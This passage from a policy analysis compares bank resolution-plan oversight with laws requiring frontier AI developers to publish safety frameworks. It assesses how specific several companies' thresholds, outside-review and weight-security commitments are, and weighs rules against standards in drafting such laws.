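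Individual feedback probably made more difference. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) argued that the lack of meaningful feedback through three filings had "significantly impaired" the process. It pointed out that some smaller banks, which filed later, had received more guidance through questions and meetings. After the 2014 letters, the largest banks began to change their businesses as well as their documents. By April 2016, all eight had joined an industry agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from cancelling certain contracts when a bank fails. Many had also rewritten contracts with important suppliers so that services would continue.

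Banks corrected their plans fastest in 2016, when the agencies combined a specific demand with a deadline and a credible threat. JPMorgan Chase wrote in its *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) that its most senior executives had worked on the response and that it had made significant changes to the plan and to "how we run our business". The bank had an obvious reason to describe its efforts this way to the public, but the agencies did accept the revised plan.

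The Federal Reserve published the letters at the same time as the threat, so the effects of the threat and the publicity can't be separated. The banks had also been working on the same problems since 2014, so some would have improved anyway. The milder grade can also work, since all four banks later fixed their derivatives weaknesses without facing sanctions. However, Citigroup's data problem remained after a full round of plans.

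### Criticisms of the regime

The first criticism is that the review process is slow. The largest banks waited two years after their first filing for individual feedback. The agencies took nine months to respond to the plans of July 2015 and ten months for those of July 2025. *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended in 2016 that the agencies extend the yearly filing cycle to give themselves time to review the plans and banks time to respond. The two-year cycle solved that problem for banks, whose structures change gradually. An AI developer can release several models in ten months, so a letter about passage B might arrive after the model that prompted it had been replaced.

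Regulators and companies both told GAO in 2016 that the regime had also raised their costs. Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, has criticised "lengthy narrative plans" and wants banks to provide the operational data that officials would need in a failure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). In April 2025, the FDIC waived content that called for "speculative analysis" under a separate rule on plans for insured banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2025, *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks*). In June 2026, it proposed removing more than half of that rule's required contents (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements*). Neither change applies to plans under section 165(d), but both suggest that regulators can ask for more description than they can use.

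Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, called the process "extralegal" in a statement quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). He objected that guidance and feedback had become binding requirements without prior notice or an opportunity for comment. This is the disadvantage of a broad test whose details regulators set by letter. Regulators' letters specified exactly what JPMorgan had to do, but other banks and the public had no say in whether those demands were sensible. An AI regulator could avoid part of the problem by consulting on general expectations first and using letters only to apply them.

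Much of the regime is secret. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one, and the agencies redacted the letters they published. JPMorgan's letter, for instance, shows that the bank relied on moving money from the parent to its subsidiaries, but the amount is redacted. The agencies also kept their assessment method confidential until April 2016, when they published it the day after a GAO report warned that this secrecy could undermine confidence in the plans.

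The most serious doubt is whether an approved plan would work in a crisis. None of the eight largest US banks has failed since the regime began, so nobody has had to carry out one of their plans. The bank failures of 2023 were a poor test of the regime. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic each had less than $250 billion in assets, and the section 165(d) rule didn't generally cover banks of that size. Credit Suisse was among the eleven banks criticised in 2014, but its US plan covered only its American operations. Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the whole bank instead of putting it through resolution.

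Even so, these failures showed how little time a regulator may have. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. The FDIC has since planned tests of how quickly insured banks can fill a virtual data room with the information potential buyers would need. Bautzer (2026) reports in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* that some people welcome the lighter requirements while others remain concerned. In a similar test for an AI framework, the developer would run passage C's trial with an official present. The official would learn more from this than from another paragraph about how the developer runs trials.

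### What would carry over to AI frameworks

The method of review would be the easiest part to copy. Each bank agency had some teams that reviewed individual firms and others that compared how all the firms dealt with a particular issue. The teams assessed seven areas, including liquidity, governance and whether the bank had responded to earlier feedback. There are few enough AI frameworks for a regulator to review them in the same way. One official could read the whole of a company's framework and would notice if a threshold led to no action. A biologist could compare the biological thresholds in all the frameworks, and would notice if one company's description of "significant help" was much vaguer than its competitors'.

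Bank regulators also know far more about the companies they supervise than AI regulators do. Examiners work inside the largest banks all year. When the agencies reviewed JPMorgan's plan, they also used supervisory information, and they noticed that the bank's funding appeared to have changed since it filed. The state AI laws and the EU Code don't place officials permanently inside developers. The EU AI Office can request documents and an Illinois auditor will visit once a year, but either could miss a test that a developer ran in March and stopped using in April.

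The lack of settled metrics is a greater obstacle. Banks and regulators already measure capital and cash in dollars, using common definitions. The agencies could therefore send JPMorgan blank tables for its derivatives and tell it to report in billions of dollars, using definitions from a form it already filed. AI developers and regulators have no equivalent unit for how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. If one developer reports that 35% of novices completed a laboratory task and another reports a score of 70% on a biology quiz, a regulator can't easily tell which model is more dangerous.

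Some criticisms don't need a common metric, however. The agencies could see without calculating anything that JPMorgan's actions weren't linked to triggers. An AI regulator could find the same fault in a framework, along with general remarks that would fit any model and reviews that cover only part of the relevant period. Those are faults of vagueness. The missing metrics would matter much more in judging adequacy, such as whether a 40% limit is safe.

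AI regulators have no reason to copy the requirement that two agencies agree. If each agency independently has a 50% chance of rejecting a vague document, the chance of rejection is 25% when both must agree and 75% when either can act alone. In the earlier example, where being specific cost a developer $5 million, rejection would have to cost more than $20 million to change the developer's decision if both agencies must agree, but only about $6.7 million if either can act alone. The actual difference would be smaller because real agencies influence each other, and the two bank regulators reached the same verdict on six of the eight banks in 2016. But the joint requirement still spared eleven banks from rejection in 2014, two in 2016 and Citigroup in 2024.

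A second agency can also prevent a mistake. If the FDIC had decided alone in 2016, Goldman Sachs would have faced a deadline and possible sanctions over faults in its plan that the Federal Reserve considered less serious. An AI developer might need similar protection from a regulator that misunderstood its tests, but a right of appeal could provide it without giving a second agency a veto.

The form of the sanction also matters. The restrictions on Wells Fargo lasted until it corrected its plan, so each month of delay could hurt the bank. The ban on acquisitions may have had little effect if the bank had no purchase in mind, but the cap on its assets would have been harder to ignore. Under the state AI laws, a developer could pay a fine and leave its framework unchanged. A rule closer to the Wells Fargo restrictions would bar a developer from releasing a new frontier model until it had corrected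 a deficiency in its framework. This would give the developer a strong reason to replace passage B quickly, but it would also give officials considerable power over a product launch, based on a document they might have misjudged.

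## What frameworks contain since the rules took effect

No AI regulator appears to have published a letter like the one JPMorgan received, so the frameworks are the best evidence of whether content requirements work. If the rules make developers more specific, frameworks written since 2025 should cover more of the required topics and describe them in terms outsiders can measure and check. The newest documents from five large developers show some gains in coverage but few in measurability.

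### The baseline in 2025

Three studies recorded what companies had written before the American laws took effect. In its survey, METR checked only whether each of twelve frameworks contained a given element. All twelve had safeguards against misuse, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation. Only Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's lacked capability thresholds.

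*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with frameworks, model cards and other documents from more than a dozen companies. It finds relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. It gives no scores and makes no claim about compliance. A passage as vague as passage A, the promise to "consider serious risks", could count as relevant, so the study mainly shows that the industry was already familiar with the Code's topics.

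The scoring by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025 is a better measure of detail. It used 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
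| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Thresholds are in the second row, where even the best provisions from across the industry, combined, scored only 39%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds of danger, and none scored more than 10% for numerical targets that safeguards must meet.

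The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed risk for decades. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

### The grades of summer 2026

The newest systematic evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. For the safety frameworks section, the institute compiled evidence on each company under SaferAI's four areas. Members of a panel of seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades.

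Reviewers graded only areas within their expertise and chose their own weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. It showed them the relevant provisions of the Code and the three state laws as background, not as a scoring guide, so a high grade doesn't mean that a framework complies with the law.

| Company | Score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade, Future of Life Institute | Documents listed in the 2026 index |
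|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025); Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | 16% | D | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |

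The other four companies had no published framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The grades therefore reflect more than the text of a framework. xAI's grade was only one step above those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The two sets of results can't show whether frameworks improved, because the graders, scales and weights all differed. However, the panel's reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, a weakness that had persisted since earlier editions of the index. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for not making clear who has the authority to decide.

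The institute writes that the five companies published and updated "fuller frameworks" as American and European deadlines approached. The dates support this for only three of them. The frameworks listed for OpenAI and xAI are older than SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Either company may have a separate compliance document that the index doesn't list. But if these are their only public frameworks, neither company revised its framework between the law's signing and June 2026.

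### Where coverage followed the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company says this document will be its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

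The legal document uses the state laws' thresholds for harm, more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's older framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's thresholds are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A biological attack that killed 70 people would therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall below the death thresholds in OpenAI's older framework and xAI's.

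Anthropic and Meta also added risks that matched their legal obligations. Anthropic didn't mention harmful manipulation when it described its framework in December, but it lists the risk in a later description, and the index marks it as new in the March version. The Code requires signatories such as Anthropic to examine manipulation, but the state laws don't. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, didn't add manipulation but did add loss of control, which the state laws cover.

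This is the best evidence that content requirements affect what companies write, but some of the new coverage is thin. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe their approaches to manipulation as exploratory. Anthropic's compliance framework deals mainly with models the company releases. California requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches the risks of internal use, but Anthropic's applies to only some internal uses, and others go through separate processes that were still "in development".

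Anthropic's voluntary policy is more specific about internal use. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The requirement covers at least any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy rather than Anthropic's other document because they considered it more comprehensive.

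### Five biological thresholds

The tables below mark each framework on four of the five properties of a specific commitment. They leave out the fifth, coverage, because all five frameworks at least mention each topic. The marks are judgements about the wording and do not measure how careful a company is in practice.

| Framework | Threshold for biological weapons | Measurable | Tied to an action | Outsiders can check | Gives reasons |
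|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy 3.0 | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Google DeepMind, wording of 3.0 | Help that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No | Partly | No | No |
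| Meta, version 2 | Model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| xAI, August 2025 | No detailed help with five steps in making a weapon | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

The first four thresholds closely resemble passage B, with its "significant help" to novices. If 35% of novices succeeded in the laboratory trial, each of these companies could argue either that its model had reached the threshold or that it hadn't. OpenAI gives a baseline, the tools of 2021, but doesn't specify how much help would count. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since the version quoted here, but Future of Life Institute describes all the new thresholds as qualitative.

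According to the index, Anthropic's compliance framework has the same thresholds for these weapons as its voluntary policy, so writing for the regulator didn't make the thresholds more measurable.

The link between thresholds and actions is also incomplete. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that even a named level such as OpenAI's "High" can leave the required safeguards unclear. The index criticises xAI because its framework has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

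Meta and xAI explain their reasoning better. Meta publishes scenarios to explain why an ability matters, such as one in which a small group with little skill carries out complex laboratory work. xAI identified its five steps by working with outside experts to study how someone might make a weapon. Neither company explains why its threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

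This difficulty is understandable in biology, but companies can be more precise about other risks. Meta's newer framework sorts models by their scores on cyberattack tests. A model that falls below the cut-off on a simple set of challenges can't be rated above "moderate", while a model that passes moves on to a harder set. The index's reviewers still complain that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds.

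Anthropic and OpenAI each define a threshold for AI research by comparison with past progress. Anthropic's applies when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is one model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both thresholds specify a multiple and a period for comparison, though people could still dispute how to measure progress.

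### Five approaches to outside assessment

| Framework | What it promises | Measurable | Tied to an action | Outsiders can check | Gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy 3.0 | Yearly review of procedures; outside review of some risk reports | Mostly | Partly | Yes, for risk reports | Partly |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Outside tests of safeguards if necessary and available; independent security audits for "High" models | Partly | Partly | No | No |
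| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Possible advice from outside experts | No | No | No | No |
| Meta, 1.1 | Outside experts "where relevant" | No | No | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Possible outside review, with stated levels of access | Partly | No | No | No |

Anthropic's rules are by far the most specific. Version 3.0 of its framework requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the AI research threshold, and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

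Anthropic must send the almost unredacted report to at least one reviewer within a week of submitting it to its board. It must ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may criticise both the report and the company's conduct, as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information.

These rules address a fault that Stelling and colleagues had found in all twelve earlier frameworks, which each scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Version 3.0 comes close to making that promise, at least for reviews of Risk Reports.

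However, Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable and whether the redactions are significant, and it doesn't promise to act on a critical review. The separate yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and its scope is essentially the same as in the previous version.

SB 53 probably didn't cause this improvement, because Anthropic could have complied with a much shorter description of its approach to outside assessment, and it put the new rules in its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind's revised framework still has no internal or external audit mechanism, according to Future of Life Institute, which also recommends that Meta establish one.

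### Five approaches to protecting model weights

| Framework | What it promises | Measurable | Tied to an action | Outsiders can check | Gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy 3.0 | At least its current "ASL-3" protections | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Detailed controls for "High" models, little detail for "Critical" ones | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
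| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | RAND security levels matched to thresholds | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Meta, 1.1 | At the critical level, access only for "a small number of experts" | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Appropriate information security standards" | No | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, which makes its security recommendations easier to compare with other companies'. It recommends at least SL2 for models that reach its cyberattack threshold. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company also explained why some abilities call for more security, such as the risk that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. But it only "recommended" stronger security in that case, which is a weaker commitment than promising to provide it.

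Anthropic also uses the scale. Version 3.0 of its framework recommends that the whole industry use security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can help expert teams create new biological weapons or that can automate AI research. For its own models, Anthropic promises at least its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it already uses. For models that can automate AI research, it also promises ambitious security research projects and comprehensive monitoring of its AI development.

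xAI's framework contains even less than the one-sentence minimal answer to California's paragraph on security, which at least mentioned employees' access and outside intruders. By contrast, Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names specific encryption standards. It received the highest score for security measures from Stelling and colleagues, at 74%, while xAI received 0%. Amazon's example weakens the trade groups' argument that security descriptions need to be general, though it doesn't show that every detail is safe to publish.

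Outsiders have little chance of checking any of these promises. The index doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. An independent security audit, which OpenAI requires for "High" models, is a partial substitute for checking directly if readers can trust the auditor.

### What companies changed between versions

| Company | More specific | Less specific or weaker | Little more than a heading |
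|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harm figures in the legal document; rules for outside reviewers | Safeguards for future models; timing of assessments; pause commitment | Manipulation; some internal uses |
| Google DeepMind | Additional thresholds for less severe harm | Pause commitments | Manipulation |
| Meta | Two outcomes for loss of control | Pause commitments | Radiological and nuclear risks |

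The index lists no newer version of OpenAI's or xAI's framework.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework mostly had a single level of concern for each ability. Version 3.1 adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe harm, which give the company an earlier point at which to act. But the framework doesn't define "severe" or "significant" in detail, so two people could still disagree about which level a model had reached.

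Anthropic also rewrote its biological thresholds. In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, as quoted by METR, the lower threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological weapons, and adds that they must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold previously referred to substantial help for state weapons programmes. It now requires potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. This comparison makes the threshold easier to picture, but also makes it very high.

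The criteria for when to run assessments became less measurable. Anthropic previously tied new assessments to a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements after training. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 full marks for using both time and computing power. Version 3.0 still sets a schedule for Risk Reports, but between reports it relies on Anthropic's judgement of whether a new model is "significantly more capable".

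Anthropic also stopped listing in advance the controls that more dangerous models would need. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its safeguards. A developer could adopt a better safeguard without first rewriting its policy, as the trade groups wanted when they opposed the July draft of SB 53, but outsiders have fewer commitments to check before the model exists.

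### Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 did. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That commitment already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 goes much further by making any commitment to delay depend on what competitors do.

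| Situation once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
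| A competitor with weak protections has such a model or will soon have one | No commitment to delay |

A pause would hurt Anthropic most in the last situation. The company could continue, but it would have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would also have to approve the report if this comparison played a major role in the decision.

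Neither commitment to delay applies to a model that helps novices make a pathogen but can't speed up AI research enough to count as highly capable. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better ones. It expects these to be sufficient but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible if a pause wouldn't influence other developers. Critics can reply that competitors will use the same reasoning, so nobody will pause. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel also found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google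 DeepMind and Meta.

SB 53 didn't prevent the change, because Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document. The law probably wouldn't have prevented it even if the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's only framework, because developers only have to publish and justify material changes, and Anthropic did both. None of the three state laws requires a developer to promise a pause or to keep such a promise in the next version of its framework.

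In December, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would stop companies from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly". Two months later, the company withdrew one of its best-known commitments, openly and at length. The new text is more specific about when Anthropic would delay, but it requires a delay in fewer situations. Requiring developers to describe their policies can't stop them from becoming less strict, because a weaker policy can be just as easy to describe.

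The EU Code restricts the decision to proceed, but Anthropic still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

### How much the evidence can support

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks after SB 53 took effect, according to the index, so a single company's decision can change the overall result. There is also no control group of similar developers not covered by the laws, because the Chinese companies in the index have no published frameworks.

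Factors other than the laws also influenced the frameworks. Meta might have added loss of control to its framework because the state definition includes it, or because AI agents had become more capable. Competition could explain the weaker pause commitments, as Anthropic's own account suggests. Companies also knew about the Code long before they could read the final text of SB 53, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

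A framework's resemblance to the law doesn't by itself show that the law changed anything. Legislators based many of their requirements on existing frameworks, which may explain some of the resemblance. Anthropic describes much of its compliance framework as an "evolution" of practices it had followed for years.

A fairer test would have the same graders apply the same criteria to the old and new versions. Stelling and colleagues designed a fixed scoring method partly for this purpose. Even that test would miss details that companies give only to regulators. OpenAI signed the Code, which requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but manipulation isn't among the risks tracked in its public framework. The public framework doesn't show whether OpenAI put those tiers in a confidential framework for the AI Office or didn't write them at all.

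## How much detail a law should demand

Most published thresholds still resemble passage B, which promises "appropriate safeguards" if a model gives "significant help" to novices. A legislature could demand more detail, but it would have to decide how much to specify in the law and how much to leave to developers, regulators and courts.

### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal requirement whose content lawmakers settle in advance, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the content to whoever later applies it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule usually takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to find the right answer before anyone acts. A standard usually takes more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and the court then has to decide.

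A rule is therefore a better investment if the same question comes up often. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule on biological trials would cost $3 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each model, while a standard would cost $200,000 to write and $110,000 to apply to each model. The total costs would be equal after 28 models. If developers released ten frontier models a year, the rule would have to last almost three years to be worth writing. Rapid change favours standards because a rule may become outdated before then.

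The distinction also applies to the promises developers make in their frameworks. The 40% limit in passage C is a rule. Passage B is a standard, but the developer decides what counts as "significant" help, and can do so after seeing the test results. Unlike a judge deciding whether a driver's speed was reasonable, the developer may have a stake in the answer, such as a product waiting for release.

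### Companies that write their own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate a company. For biological risk, a government could require every developer to install a particular filter (technology-based regulation), or prohibit models that help more than 20% of novices complete a task (performance-based regulation). It could also require each developer to write its own plan for controlling the risk, and usually to follow it (management-based regulation). Laws on safety frameworks mostly take this third approach.

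US food safety rules show how specific such plans can be. Since 1996, the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry companies to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard. For each point, the company must set its own limit and state how it will monitor that limit and what it will do if something goes wrong.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where the government can't easily measure results and where companies differ or often change their technology. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure of safety, and although there are few developers, their methods change quickly.

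The table orders several requirements by how much they specify in advance, from least to most. The two chemical examples come from Coglianese and Lazer.

| Requirement | What it fixes in advance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals: evaluate "appropriate technologies" for using less | The need for an evaluation | What counts as appropriate |
| California's SB 53: describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | The topics | The method and the amount of detail |
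| New York's RAISE Act: describe the same topics "in detail" | The topics, and that a bare mention isn't enough | How much more is enough |
| Federal rule on chemical accidents: "clear instructions or steps" for eight situations, such as an emergency shutdown | The situations and the form of the answer | The steps |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1: "measurable" risk tiers | The kind of threshold | The measure and the level |
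| State laws' coverage test: 10^26 operations | The number | Almost nothing |

"In detail" and "measurable" are both standards, because a court or regulator may have to decide what they mean. But Measure 4.1 requires a developer to write a rule for itself, whereas a developer can comply with New York's law by writing a long description of a process that depends on its own judgement. The rule on chemical accidents suggests that a law could instead require every threshold to include a test, a result and an action, as in the invented rule for New York, and let developers choose them.

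### Outdated tests and manipulated numbers

The most common objection to detailed laws is that they go out of date. Governor Newsom wrote in his message vetoing SB 1047 that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the AI Act's computing thresholds may soon be a poor guide to risk, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that an overly broad definition of frontier models would burden relatively harmless ones.

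Both organisations are discussing which models a law should cover, but tests of dangerous abilities can become outdated just as quickly. For example, METR revised the AI research tier in its template after three months.

A legislature could let a regulator update the details. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer every year. The revisions would have taken into account international standards, comments from academics and industry, and whether outsiders could verify who was covered. The legislature later removed this power, but it could have let the Attorney General update thresholds in the same way.

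A stronger reply is that the objection applies to numbers in statutes, not in frameworks. If the law only requires developers to set a measurable threshold, a developer can replace an obsolete test and publish its reasons.

But developers can manipulate even a number they chose themselves. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can encourage "a box-ticking attitude". A developer might give the novices too little time, or repeat a trial until the model passed. Suppose a model's true success rate is 43%, above passage C's limit. About 24% of trials with 100 novices would still produce a result below 40% by chance. If the developer ran three trials and reported only the lowest result, it would have a 56% chance of appearing to pass.

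In passage C, the developer guards against this by promising to publish all results, and a law could require the same. It could also make developers explain why the task is a fair substitute for a step in making a weapon. Vague wording doesn't prevent manipulation, since a developer following passage B can simply decide that 43% isn't significant. A developer following passage C would have to distort the trial, which leaves records that an auditor or whistleblower could reveal.

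A regulator could also run its own tests. The Department of Agriculture combines companies' food safety plans with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which it checks by taking samples. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers because they partly measured contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI regulator would therefore need clear legal authority to set and check limits of its own.

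### Secrecy and minimal plans

The trade groups' concern that published details could help attackers justifies filing those details confidentially, but not leaving them out of the framework. Massachusetts keeps companies' plans for reducing toxic chemicals confidential, though Coglianese and Lazer point out that this removes any pressure local communities might have applied.

Confidential filing also makes the regulator's expertise more important, because nobody else can criticise the plan. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversees. In 2002, government auditors found that those inspectors could judge whether a company was following its food safety plan, but not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans they oversaw.

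The objection that companies will write as little as they can, whatever the law demands, is harder to answer. Coglianese and Lazer expect some to produce plans that minimise their own costs instead of maximising the public benefit. A duty to carry out the plan can make this worse. In one of their examples, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study has an expected benefit of $100,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

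Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected benefit of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of the study, so the company would prefer not to do the study. An AI developer could similarly avoid a trial that might force it to delay a release. If the law required more detail, the developer might write more about its existing tests without adding the trial it had avoided.

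A law can reduce this problem by requiring certain tests and by having someone review the plan before the company relies on it. Canada requires fish processors to get their food safety plans approved in advance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected processors only once a year. Three years after the American rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Coglianese and Lazer give no comparable figure for Canada, so this doesn't prove that advance approval works better. But they argue that regulators should get involved early when it is hard to specify in advance what makes a plan acceptable, which is true of AI.

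The main disadvantage of early review is the amount of work it requires. US workplace rules on dangerous chemicals cover more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to approve every plan. This is hardly a problem for AI frameworks because there are so few of them.

Some companies do more than the law requires once they have studied a problem. Massachusetts requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of their planned projects. But these projects often save money, and a safeguard that delays a profitable model doesn't, so the survey is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave.

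### Small and new developers

A detailed requirement can cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $1 million trial takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 5% if it is $20 million. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a minimum revenue of $100 million to SB 53 to protect startups, and the enacted law raised it to $500 million.

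An exemption like this answers the objection, but it would let a new developer with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue train a dangerous model without writing a framework. The July draft partly addressed this by requiring the Attorney General to propose a solution to the legislature if he found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk. He couldn't have extended the law to them himself.

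Specific requirements can also help small companies. If rules are cheaper to interpret, as Kaplow argues, a company with one lawyer may prefer a list of acceptable tests to guessing what "in detail" means. Concern for small developers is therefore a reason to exempt them or give them a template, but not a reason to let the largest companies be vague.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

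Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles and probably moving towards rules over time. They add that some requirements could already be rules, because the right amount of detail varies by subject. Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better for anyone who disputes them. Four of the assumptions suggest signs that would show when to move to rules.

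| Assumption | A sign that it no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing rapidly | Experts agree which test results indicate real danger, and their answer stays the same for several years |
| Many safety practices are still new | Different laboratories run the same test on a model and get similar results |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access | Officials can repeat a developer's trial and find its mistakes |
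| Developers can cope with uncertainty | Developers delay safe products because they can't tell what the law requires |

By these signs, security is closer to being ready for rules than biology, because security already has RAND's scale and biology still has no agreed measure. A legislature could therefore set a minimum security level now and let developers choose their own biological thresholds for a few more years.

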